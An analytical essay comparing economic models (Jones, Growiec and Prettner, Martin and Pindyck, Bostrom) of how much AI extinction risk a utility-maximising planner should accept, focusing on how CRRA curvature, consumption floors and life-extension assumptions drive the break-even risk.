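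The answers also change a lot with the VSL. If it were $5 million, v would be about 3, and at a 1 percent yearly risk the accepted totals would be 50 percent with log utility, 10 percent with γ = 2 and 5 percent with γ = 3. At $20 million, v would be about 12 and none of the three planners would start. Hall and Jones fitted their curve to $3 million, near the bottom of a range of about $2 million to $9 million. At $5 million, their model put the best health share for 2000 at 28 percent, almost double the actual share.

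According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones warns that none of his results, including the one-in-three figure, are predictive or prescriptive, and worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said the result had taught him "I'm not log utility at all", because he would never take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. That is a reasonable way to use the model, since the result is evidence against log utility if you're more sure that the gamble is wrong than that your utility is logarithmic.

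### A single gamble

An AI race may be closer to a single gamble than to a yearly hazard, and Jones's second model covers this case. Switching on the AI kills everyone at once with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows faster from then on. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, net of births.

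Since death has a value of zero, the break-even risk simplifies to

r* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is the discounted total of utility over all future years. Jones worked it out for 10 percent growth and for a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and then for each of these again with the death rate halved:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
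|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near-log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1 percent risk when γ = 2, because utility today is 6 and cannot rise above 7. The most that extra consumption can add is therefore one seventh of the utility a survivor would then have. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, on a discounted basis, which leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1 percent. When γ = 3, utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 6.5, so the gap is one thirteenth of the ceiling. Ordinary growth closes two thirds of it, which leaves one thirty-ninth, or 2.6 percent.

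At γ = 1.01 the ceiling on utility is 106, so more consumption could add up to 100 to today's utility of 6, compared with at most 1 when γ is 2. With log utility, or any γ below 1, there is no ceiling. The break-even risk for infinite consumption is then 100 percent, so a planner would accept any gamble for it short of certain annihilation. Jones calls this unappealing, and thinks it fits with the large economic literature that prefers γ above 1.

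### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the break-even risk far more than infinite wealth does. If utility stayed constant, a future in which 1 percent of people die each year and utility is discounted by another 1 percent a year would be worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of today's utility. With a death rate of 0.5 percent, it would be worth 1/0.015, or 67 years. A gamble on 67 years against a sure 50 breaks even at a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, even if no one gets richer. With γ = 2 and growth left at 2 percent, Jones's formula gives 26 percent. Raising growth to 10 percent adds only about three percentage points.

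Extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, aren't limited by the ceiling on utility. In his 2025 talk, Jones said, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." A person who thinks only about her own survival would gladly trade her risk of dying from cancer for an equal risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. A planner who simply adds up such people's utilities must make the same trade, although Jones notes that many would judge extinction differently from the same number of separate deaths.

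A lower discount rate strengthens the effect of reduced mortality on the break-even risk. Jones lowers the rate until a future with today's death rate is worth about 180 years of present utility and one with half that death rate is worth 2,000. The break-even risk of a singularity that also halves the death rate then rises above 90 percent, even with γ = 3. If the death rate doesn't change, the lower discount rate reduces the break-even risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys more and the gain from consumption is still small.

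Since the birth rate stays constant in this model, fewer deaths also make the population grow faster forever. To test whether this growth drives the result, Jones considers a world in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up their utilities would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange.

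For an AI race, the weaker assumption is that nobody ever gets the cures without the gamble. Restraint usually means a slower path to the same technology. If restraint delivers the halved death rate 20 years later, the safe future is worth 61 years of present utility instead of 50, and the break-even risk falls from 25 percent to about 8 percent. Jones mentions that waiting until AI is safer may be the best choice, but he leaves this option out of the model. Anyone who uses his 25 to 30 percent to defend racing needs to explain why a slower path would lose the medical gains rather than postpone them.

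A planner who accepts a gamble should still pay to improve its odds. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same curve with γ = 2 and a $10 million VSL, about 180 times yearly consumption at the newer figure of $56,000 a person. In his main case, AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the VSL is $5 million. Across 10 million simulations with other parameter values, the average is 8.1 percent. About 65 percent of the runs justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP, but a third justify nothing, because the risk is tiny or the money does little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. In the slides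 for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) settles on a more modest amount, about $100 billion a year or a third of 1 percent of US GDP, which he considers easy to justify. In the 2025 talk he guessed that actual spending was perhaps $1 billion.

### Who falls below zero

The curve has a neutral consumption level, at which being alive is exactly as good as being dead. It lies where u(c) = 0, and since Jones's calibration fixes ū, it fixes this level too. With log utility, 6 + ln c is zero when c is e^−6, or 0.25 percent of today's consumption. With γ = 2, 7 − 1/c is zero at one seventh. With γ = 3, it takes consumption of one over the square root of 13, about 28 percent of today's. In dollars, with today's consumption at $40,000:

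| γ | Neutral consumption level | Level below which a person would pay for a lower chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | $100 a year | $270 |
| 2 | $5,700 | $11,400 |
| 3 | $11,100 | $19,200 |

The last column comes from an anomaly that Rosen found. Suppose two people with γ = 2 have $7,000 each to live on, with no earnings, and whoever outlives the other inherits the money. Each has a utility of 1.29, so both prefer being alive to being dead. But if they toss a coin and the loser dies, the winner has $14,000 and a utility of 4.14. The toss has an expected utility of 2.07, so both would agree to it. Rosen showed that this happens wherever v is below 1. The effect is weaker for people who live on their earnings, because those are lost when they die. Hall and Jones acknowledge in a footnote that their own curve can behave this way at low consumption. They reply that the planner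 in their model already chooses the best death rate, so no such gain remains. That may be enough for a study of US health spending, but it doesn't make the neutral level more believable.

When γ is 2 or 3, Jones's own comparisons imply that many people have lived below the income at which life is as good as death. He puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, and says people there are not much better off than most people in history were. One fiftieth of $40,000 is $800. A year of life on $800 has a utility of −43 at γ = 2, against +6 for the average American, and about −1,240 at γ = 3. Even the average American of 1870, on roughly an eighteenth of today's income, would have been better off dead at either value. People who live on such amounts today work hard to keep themselves and their children alive, and it's hard to believe that they are all making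 a mistake. Only log utility gives them a positive score, about 2.1, but it also makes a one-in-three chance of extinction acceptable.

Raising the VSL lifts ū and lowers the neutral level, but bringing that level down to $1,000 would take a VSL of about $62 million with γ = 2 and about $1.3 billion with γ = 3. The problem is that ū fits the curve at only one point, the average American, and γ determines the rest. Growiec and Prettner similarly object that one parameter determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

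Jones could reasonably reply that he never uses the bottom of the curve. In his models consumption starts at the US level and only rises, so with γ = 2 the utility of the living stays between 6 and 7. The break-even risk depends on those two numbers and on the zero assigned to death. A curve that matched his above $40,000 and gave sensible values to poverty would produce the same table of risks. On this view, the neutral level is a by-product of a convenient formula, like the infinite loss at zero consumption.

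This works for a planner who considers only people on US incomes and only two outcomes, growth and extinction. It fails once the planner counts everyone who would die. Jones observes that poor people would accept bigger gambles because extra money does more for them, which is plausible above the neutral level. With γ = 2, someone on $20,000 should start using AI if the yearly risk is below 4 percent, compared with 1.67 percent for someone on $40,000. But anyone below the neutral level of $5,700 would accept certain death, and a planner who adds up utilities would count that person's death as a gain. If one person in eight lived on $800 a year and everyone else on $40,000, total utility at γ = 2 would be slightly below zero, and the planner would prefer extinction even if AI offered nothing in return.

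It also fails if the losing outcome leaves poor survivors. Suppose a race ends either in unlimited wealth or in a disaster that leaves everyone alive on $4,000 a year. With γ = 3, those survivors have a utility of −43.5, and the break-even risk is 0.5 / 50, or 1 percent. If the disaster kills everyone instead, the break-even risk is 0.5 / 6.5, or 7.7 percent, so the planner would accept nearly eight times as much risk.

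## A consumption floor at subsistence

Jones fixes the CRRA curve by adding a constant to the utility of being alive. Another fix is to pick a subsistence level of consumption, set utility to zero there and count anyone below it as dead, since people who consume too little die. Death also has a utility of zero, so no living person can have lower utility than a dead one, and a disaster that leaves poor survivors can't rank below extinction.

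Choosing the level of the floor is the hard part. When γ is above 1, the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on that level, and the best-known AI paper to use a floor seems to have set it at about one dollar a year.

### Consumption in multiples of subsistence

Growiec and Prettner divide a person's consumption by the minimum needed to stay alive. If C is the resulting multiple, utility is

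u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ), or u(C) = ln C when γ = 1.

Someone at subsistence has a C of 1 and a utility of 0. At γ = 2 the formula becomes 1 − 1/C, so twice subsistence gives a utility of 0.5, ten times gives 0.9, and no amount of consumption gives more than 1. With log utility, the same two consumption levels give 0.69 and 2.30, and utility has no ceiling.

Dividing consumption by the subsistence level also makes the choice of units irrelevant, since a person who consumes 50 times that level does so whether you count in dollars or thousands of dollars.

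### Why a floor and a death constant are the same operation

Let m be the subsistence level as a fraction of today's consumption, so that C = c/m. For any γ other than 1, the floor formula then rearranges to

u = m^(γ−1) × [m^(1−γ)/(γ−1) + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)].

The factor in front is positive, multiplies every utility and leaves death at zero, so it changes no decision. The expression in brackets is Jones's curve, with ū = m^(1−γ)/(γ−1). At γ = 2, ū is 1/m, so his ū of 7 is equivalent to a floor at one seventh of today's consumption. With log utility, ū is −ln m, so his ū of 6 is equivalent to a floor at about one four-hundredth. Weitzman's starvation cut-off D is a third way of writing the same curve.

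Each version fixes the consumption level at which utility is zero. Jones derives that level from the value of a statistical life (VSL). Starting from subsistence means choosing the level directly, which implies a VSL.

The two approaches differ only below the crossing point, where Jones's curve treats a person as alive but worse off than dead, and a floor treats the person as dead, with a utility of 0. In the disaster that leaves everyone on $4,000 a year, a floor at the crossing point of Jones's γ = 3 curve keeps poverty from ranking below extinction only by counting all the survivors as dead, which raises the break-even risk from 1 percent to 7.7 percent. A believable floor therefore has to be lower than any level of consumption that people actually live on.

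The word "subsistence" also involves a value judgement. Biology determines when a person starves, but not how good life is just above that point, and the formula makes it barely better than being dead. If you think such a life is worth a great deal, or is worse than death, you could keep the starvation line where it is and add a constant to the utility of everyone alive. If consumption starts at today's level and only rises, the break-even risk then depends on the constant, as it does for Jones, and not on the starvation line.

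### What the floor does to the break-even risk

Suppose the safe option keeps consumption at today's level, winning multiplies it by 100, and losing kills everyone. With γ = 2 and a floor at a hundredth of today's consumption, today's utility is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99, and winning gives 1 − 1/10,000, or 0.9999. Winning adds 0.0099 and extinction would destroy all 0.9999, so the break-even risk is 0.99 percent. Other floors give:

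| Floor (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 0.0099% | 0.000001% |

A lower floor moves today's utility closer to the ceiling, so there is less to gain, while extinction still loses all of it. Even with infinite consumption as the prize, the break-even risk is only m^(γ−1), where m is the floor as a fraction of today's consumption. At γ = 2 this equals m, so a planner with a floor of 1 percent will never accept more than a 1 percent risk. A hundredfold increase in consumption already brings the break-even risk to about 99 percent of that limit, which is why the tolerated risk at γ = 2 is nearly proportional to the floor. At γ = 3 it varies with the square of the floor, and at γ = 1.5 roughly with the square root.

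Log utility is much less sensitive to the floor. The break-even risk is ln 100 / (ln 100 + ln(1/m)), so a floor a thousand times lower only halves that risk, from 67 to 33 percent.

### The risk that Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates

Growiec and Prettner study "transformative AI", meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans without help. They break the path to disaster into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p1), that it takes over the main decisions in society (p2), that its goals then conflict with human flourishing (p3), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when circumstances change (p4). The probability of doom is

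p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If each of the four probabilities is 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. The aim is to find how much p(doom) a planner would accept, not to forecast it.

In the model, the growth explosion requires the takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Without a takeover, consumption grows 1.75 percent a year forever and AI poses no extinction risk. With one, consumption grows 30 percent a year in the main case. In the simplest gamble, the AI kills everyone at once with probability p3, and otherwise the fast growth lasts forever. The table below gives the tolerated risks when the future is discounted at 3 percent a year. Its last column gives the range as growth under AI varies from 5 to 40 percent and the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 percent.

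| γ | Tolerated risk of immediate extinction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 5.5% to 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.05% to 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.0001% to 0.0013% |

(At one point the text of the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent. The table entry is 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28 percent, and the paper's own discussion of the results uses that number.)

With γ at 0.7 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because the value of the good outcome is infinite.

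With a baseline of γ = 1.5, which they regard as empirically reasonable, they conclude that society should develop transformative AI only if p(doom) is below 0.28 percent. As recently as February 2026, Growiec used a baseline of γ = 2 in the seminar slides *The Economics of Transformative AI* and put the limit at one in a hundred thousand. Moving γ from 2 to 1.5 raised the limit about 240-fold. Both limits are far below the p(doom) of 10 to 25 percent that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned in interviews.

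Extinction might also come later. Growiec and Prettner calculate how long 30 percent growth would have to last for a planner to accept certain extinction afterwards. The planner requires at least 196 years at γ = 1.5 and at least 379 at γ = 2. With log utility 42 years is enough, so the planner would accept extinction within the lifetime of people already born. If the yearly risk of extinction instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner at γ = 1.5 never accepts the AI.

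### Why the answer is so far from Jones's

At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk in a single gamble. At the same γ and growth, with a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a risk of about 0.0009 percent. The two papers use the same curve. Almost all of the gap comes from how far above the zero point consumption starts, and little of it comes from their different discount and growth rates.

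With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling of 1 and starts 1/C₀ below it, where C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. This shortfall shrinks as consumption grows. Averaged over the whole future with a 3 percent discount rate, it is 63 percent of its starting size if consumption grows 1.75 percent a year (0.03 / 0.0475), and 9 percent if consumption grows 30 percent a year (0.03 / 0.33). The planner therefore gains about 0.54/C₀ from the AI and would lose almost 1 from extinction, so the tolerated risk is roughly 0.54/C₀.

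The table's unrounded entry, a tolerated risk of 0.00115 percent, then implies a C₀ of about 47,000. This value also reproduces the entries for γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, so the calculation appears to start from consumption about 47,000 times subsistence.

The starting value resembles average American consumption, which *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita* (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2024) puts at $46,576 a year in early 2024, at 2017 prices. Most likely, the value is American consumption in dollars, and nobody divided it by an actual subsistence level. If so, "subsistence" is one dollar a year, and the protection against arbitrary units is lost. Counting in cents would cut the tolerated risk at γ = 2 to about 0.00001 percent, and counting in thousands of dollars would raise it to 1.2 percent.

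Replacing 47,000 with other multiples, and keeping the 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, gives these tolerated risks:

| Today's consumption ÷ subsistence | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 79% | 25% | 7.8% |

The multiple of 7 comes from Jones's calibration at γ = 2, where it raises the tolerated risk almost 7,000-fold. The full range of growth and discount rates in Growiec and Prettner's table changes that risk only tenfold. With the multiple of 7, Jones's growth rates of 2 and 10 percent, and his combined rate of 2 percent a year for deaths and discounting, their formula gives exactly his 4.9 percent.

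Jones's VSL puts the zero point in a different place for each γ, so the multiple is 7 only at γ = 2. With log utility it is about 400, which gives a tolerated risk of 59 percent, and at γ = 1.5 it is 16, which gives a tolerated risk of 16 percent. The baseline limit of 0.28 percent rules out AI on every estimate that the company heads have given, but a limit of 16 percent falls in the middle of their range and so rules it out on only some of them. The comparison is rough, because their guesses also allow for the chance that no AI ever takes over, so the risk from a takeover itself should be higher.

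A floor of one dollar a year also implies that people place an oddly high value on their lives. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or $2.2 billion, and forty years are worth some $88 billion. Someone with that VSL would want nearly $9 million to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. At γ = 1.5 she would want about $80,000, still far more than the $1,000 implied by a VSL of $10 million. Only the log curve comes close to that VSL, at about $20 million.

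The same floor makes destitution look almost harmless. On the γ = 2 curve, $100 a year has a utility of 0.99 and $47,000 a year has 0.99998. The planner would rather cut everyone to $100 a year than accept a 1 percent risk of extinction, even though everyone would soon die on that income.

One of the paper's conclusions holds up much better than the tolerated risks. Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year and forever, to turn a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction into a guaranteed good outcome. Even with log utility the share is 87.5 percent, and it falls only to 70 percent if consumption starts at 7 times subsistence instead of 47,000 times. They use this result to argue that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and a mistaken floor doesn't undermine that argument.

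### The authors' caveats

Growiec and Prettner say that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and the table supports this. They assume that growth after the takeover is constant and certain. They suggest that future work use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which have separate parameters for risk and for spreading consumption over time. That would be an improvement, but the model would still need a zero point.

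Growiec and Prettner also leave out any gain in life expectancy, and accept that including one would favour the gamble. This omission matters because the gain from halving the death rate in Jones's medical scenario hardly depends on the floor. That gain would justify a risk of about 25 percent even if consumption started at 47,000 times subsistence. They treat life expectancy as a question about other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and reply that AI might make those worse. This is a fair point about extinction, but it doesn't address Jones's case, which is about curing diseases.

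### A floor at a believable level

A floor still makes sense, because people starve before their consumption reaches zero. Stopping the utility curve at the floor removes the infinite loss. Setting the floor at a real subsistence level also avoids the worst feature of Jones's calibration, under which many poor people would be better off dead.

Requiring that no living person score below zero limits the risk the planner should tolerate. The floor can be no higher than $800 a year, a fiftieth of American consumption. That is Jones's rough figure for average consumption in the poorest countries, where many people live on less. In the scenario above, with 30 percent growth and no gain in life expectancy, the planner should tolerate a risk of at most 1.1 percent at γ = 2 and 8.8 percent at γ = 1.5. A lower floor would reduce both figures. The requirement supports much of Growiec and Prettner's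 caution without the one-dollar floor.

A floor at $800 also implies a VSL of about $78 million at γ = 2 and $19 million at γ = 1.5, both above the range of $2 million to $9 million that Hall and Jones took from the literature. Log utility implies about $6 million, which is within that range. Of the three curves, only log utility therefore agrees with both the lives of the poor and the price people put on small risks, but under it a planner accepts a 68 percent chance of extinction.

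Someone who finds that unacceptable, as most people would, could drop the assumption that a single γ describes the whole curve from $800 to $40,000 and beyond, or stop using one person's VSL to value the death of everyone. Growiec and Prettner offer some support for the second option. They note that it's unclear how attitudes to risk add up across a population, and they cite Robson and Samuelson's evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately. A gene can survive if each of its carriers faces an independent one-in-ten chance of death, but not if all of them die together.

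Growiec and Prettner also give a reason to consider log utility. The decision to build transformative AI may fall to a few heads of AI companies, whose past successes suggest that they are less risk-averse than most people and who may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Growiec and Prettner therefore suggest reading the log-utility case as one in which the planner takes on some of those pressures. But who makes the decision doesn't affect how bad extinction would be. A reckless executive might well accept a 45 percent risk, but that would be a reason to take the decision away from him, not to use log utility in the planner's calculation.

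## Extinction as the sum of individual deaths or as something more

A death constant and a consumption floor both give one person's death a finite value. To score extinction, Jones's planner multiplies that value by the number of people who die. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies therefore lowers expected utility as much as the certain death of one person in ten, though Jones accepts that many people would judge the two differently. The multiplication is right if extinction is bad only because people lose their lives. If extinction also destroys something beyond those lives, such as the generations that would have followed, the multiplication understates the loss and makes the break-even risk too high.

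### Losing people and losing consumption

Economists usually model disasters as falls in consumption, although a pandemic does most of its damage by killing people. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, compare a disaster that kills a random share of the population with one that cuts everyone's consumption by the same share. They keep the plain CRRA curve and score death as a fall in consumption to a fraction ε of its usual level. They choose ε to match the VSL, which they write as a multiple, s, of lifetime consumption:

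ε = [s(γ − 1) + 1]^(1/(1−γ)).

With s at 7, near the middle of the published estimates, and γ at 2, ε is one eighth. Jones's zero point of one seventh comes from the same arithmetic, with 6 in place of 7. Each death then costs 7 units of utility, and a fall in everyone's consumption by a share φ costs φ/(1−φ):

| Share φ | Loss if that share of people die | Loss if everyone consumes that much less | General fall in consumption that is as bad as the deaths |
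|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.11 | 41% |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.0 | 78% |
| 90% | 6.3 | 9.0 | 86% |
| 100% | 7.0 | infinite | 88% |

The 5 percent row roughly matches the influenza of 1918–19. For small shares, the deaths are about six times as bad as losing the same share of consumption. Above 86 percent, the lost consumption is worse, so on this curve a 90 percent fall in everyone's consumption is worse than the death of 90 percent of people. This reversal is again due to the neutral consumption level.

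The loss from deaths is proportional to the number of people who die, so killing everyone is exactly ten times as bad as killing a tenth of the population. This is because CRRA utility is curved in each person's consumption, not in the number of people.

Martin and Pindyck warn that the value of a statistical life (VSL) measures what people pay for small changes in risk, and that anyone would pay much more to avoid certain death. They add that the total VSL of a country's population can easily exceed the present value of its output over the next 40 years. The journal version, *Welfare costs of catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020), uses the method to show that society should be willing to pay a great deal to avert major pandemics. Multiplying deaths by the VSL is reasonable for a disaster that leaves most people alive, but extinction is much further from the small changes in risk that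 the VSL measures.

### Years of life on a CRRA curve

The best argument for adding up deaths is that everyone alive today is going to die anyway. If you die in an AI catastrophe, you lose the same years of life as if you had died of cancer that day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and notes that you can read the probability of doom as the expected share of them who die.

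In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The launch raises life expectancy if (1 − r) × 1,400 is more than 40, where r is the probability that it kills everyone. If every year counts equally, the break-even risk is therefore about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, it would be 33 percent.

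Most people wouldn't value 1,400 years of life at 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He therefore applies the plain CRRA formula to a person's total quality-adjusted life-years (years weighted by how good they are) instead of consumption. In the full model he also discounts later years. His γ measures aversion to losing years, so it need not equal the γ for consumption. He takes a middle value of 0.26, a low value of 0.15 and a high value of 0.35 from health economists' estimates of how people value longer and shorter lives.

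For any γ below 1, immediate death has a finite utility, so no constant or floor is needed. If someone has one year left and γ = 0.5, halving that time lowers utility by 0.59, halving it again by 0.41, and a third time by 0.29. Infinitely many halvings lower it by only 2 in total, so having no time left has a utility of zero. On the log curve (γ = 1), every halving lowers utility by 0.69, and with γ above 1 each loss is larger than the last, so in both cases the total loss is infinite. Zero years also describes immediate death properly, unlike zero consumption.

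With death now at zero, the break-even risk in the simplest case is 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ). The last column below applies the same curve to the assumptions of one of the paper's fuller models, in which later years are discounted at 3 percent and life after a successful launch is twice as good:

| γ over life-years | 40 years against 1,400 | Discounted, quality doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (years count equally) | 97% | 72% |
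| 0.15 | 95% | 66% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 61% |
| 0.35 | 90% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 12% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

Bostrom tests a few risk levels in the fuller model and finds that, if safety never improves, people should launch at once at a 50 percent risk and never launch at an 80 percent risk. These results are consistent with the 61 percent in the table.

The health estimates come from choices between ordinary lifespans, so they may not hold for 1,400 years. Even within ordinary lifespans, γ = 0.26 looks low. Someone with that γ would turn down the coin toss but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double her remaining years. For someone who would accept at most a 10 percent chance, γ is about 0.85, and the break-even risk for the 1,400 years falls to 42 percent, which is still very large.

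The zeros in the bottom row depend on counting only future years. Suppose a 40-year-old also counts the years she has already lived. Her total is 40 years if the launch kills her, 80 if nobody launches and 1,440 if the launch succeeds. Her break-even risk is then 81 percent with log utility and 49 percent with γ = 2. Only a newborn would still refuse all risk. So a γ of 1 or more doesn't commit anyone to treating their own death as infinitely bad.

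### Waiting instead of never launching

Refusing superintelligence forever is an extreme form of restraint. It is more realistic to delay it while researchers make the system safer, and this option lowers the break-even risk a lot, even if years count equally and future generations are given no weight.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (2.5 percent), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (0.07 percent), p the current risk of doom and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Waiting exposes people to the higher death rate, but it also lets p fall. In Bostrom's model, launching immediately is best only if

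p × (m₀ + r) is at most m₀ − m₁.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and people should launch immediately only when the risk is below about 19 percent. The threshold is 69 percent if safety work cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, and 3 percent if it cuts the risk by 50 percent a year. The 97 percent figure applies only when the alternative is never to launch.

The best delays are mostly short. With a 50 percent starting risk and progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. A more curved utility lengthens the delay slightly. With discounting, doubled quality, a 20 percent starting risk and the same rate of progress, the best policy is to launch at once when years count equally and to wait 1.1 years at γ = 0.26.

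Bostrom also expects safety research to move fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours getting to that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. But he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret programmes or turning into a permanent ban.

A pause is harder to justify in Jones's kind of model if the benefit of AI is higher consumption instead of longer life. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, tests a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowers that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. It raises welfare only when the utility curve bends relatively little and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the full tenth. The gain is at most 3.27 percent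 of the discounted value of the future. Houlden later corrected an error in a further calculation of the best pause length, and a pause is worthwhile in more cases under the new code.

Houlden also assumes the economy grows 2 percent a year without AI, growth that Jones's simplest model leaves out. In the case that changes most, the optimal length of AI use falls from 37 years to 15, because people who stop using the AI still get richer.

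### Objections to counting only the living

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, many readers criticized his starting point. Jan Kulveit argued in the comments that ordinary people want things that life-years don't capture, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the starting point, only working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He added that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He agreed that a wish for humanity to continue would matter, but said it belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

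That reply concedes a lot, because if existing people want humanity to continue, its continuation is among their interests and belongs in a calculation made for them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the related argument that any elected politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. He also thought Bostrom's reasoning would have required every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments behave much more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live, since they spend more on present amenities than on nuclear waste or the climate. But people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care enough to change the answer.

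One reader calculated how little people would have to care about later generations to choose a later launch. In the basic model, with a 20 percent starting risk and safety improving by 10 percent a year, people who think only of themselves wait eight months and can expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they will give up a tenth of that for later generations, they wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. By the model's formula, the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If they will give up half, they wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom's table covers. The case for an early launch therefore looks fragile, because it relies on people giving no weight at all to what comes after them.

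The same reader used Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom can stand for the share of people who die. On the simplest model, a lottery that kills 97 percent of humanity and gives everyone else 1,400 years of life is as good as a launch with a 97 percent risk of extinction. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the lottery, because the survivors can rebuild. Yet almost everyone would find the lottery horrifying, so the launch should look at least as bad.

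Bostrom replied in the thread that he meant the 97 percent only to show when life expectancy rises, and that he never called that level of risk acceptable. He also said that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, even if the outcomes match. The lottery would also leave the survivors and the victims with very unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself. These differences are a good reason not to treat the two cases as equivalent, but a planner who only adds up life-years can't take them into account.

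The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper does not address consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He doubts that such a majority would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, either people's γ over life-years is very close to 1 or they care about something besides their own years of life.

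### What reproduction can replace

A family can outlive every one of its members, but not the human species. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, turn this into a model. Each year every person dies with probability m, and humanity goes extinct with probability M. They leave out every other reason for discounting the future and work out how much next year's utility counts relative to this year's:

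| Whose utility counts | Weight on next year | Weight if births replace deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
| A family, or society as a whole in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| A line of genes | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α) |

Here b is the birth rate, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, allows for the half of a parent's genes that each child does not inherit. A selfish person treats her own death and human extinction alike, as she would if extinction were just the sum of individual deaths. For a family whose births replace its deaths, m disappears and only M remains. A genetic line falls between these two cases, because a child replaces only part of a parent's genome.

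Suppose the ordinary death rate m is 1 percent a year, the extinction risk M is 0.1 percent a year, and utility is the same every year. The future is then worth about 91 years of present utility to the selfish person and 1,000 to the family. Halving the extinction risk raises these values to about 95 and 2,000. Halving the ordinary death rate nearly doubles the value of the future to the selfish person, but adds nothing for the family if births fall to match. The assumption that makes extinction much worse therefore also removes the benefit of longer lives, which justifies most of the risk in Bostrom's model and much of it in Jones's.

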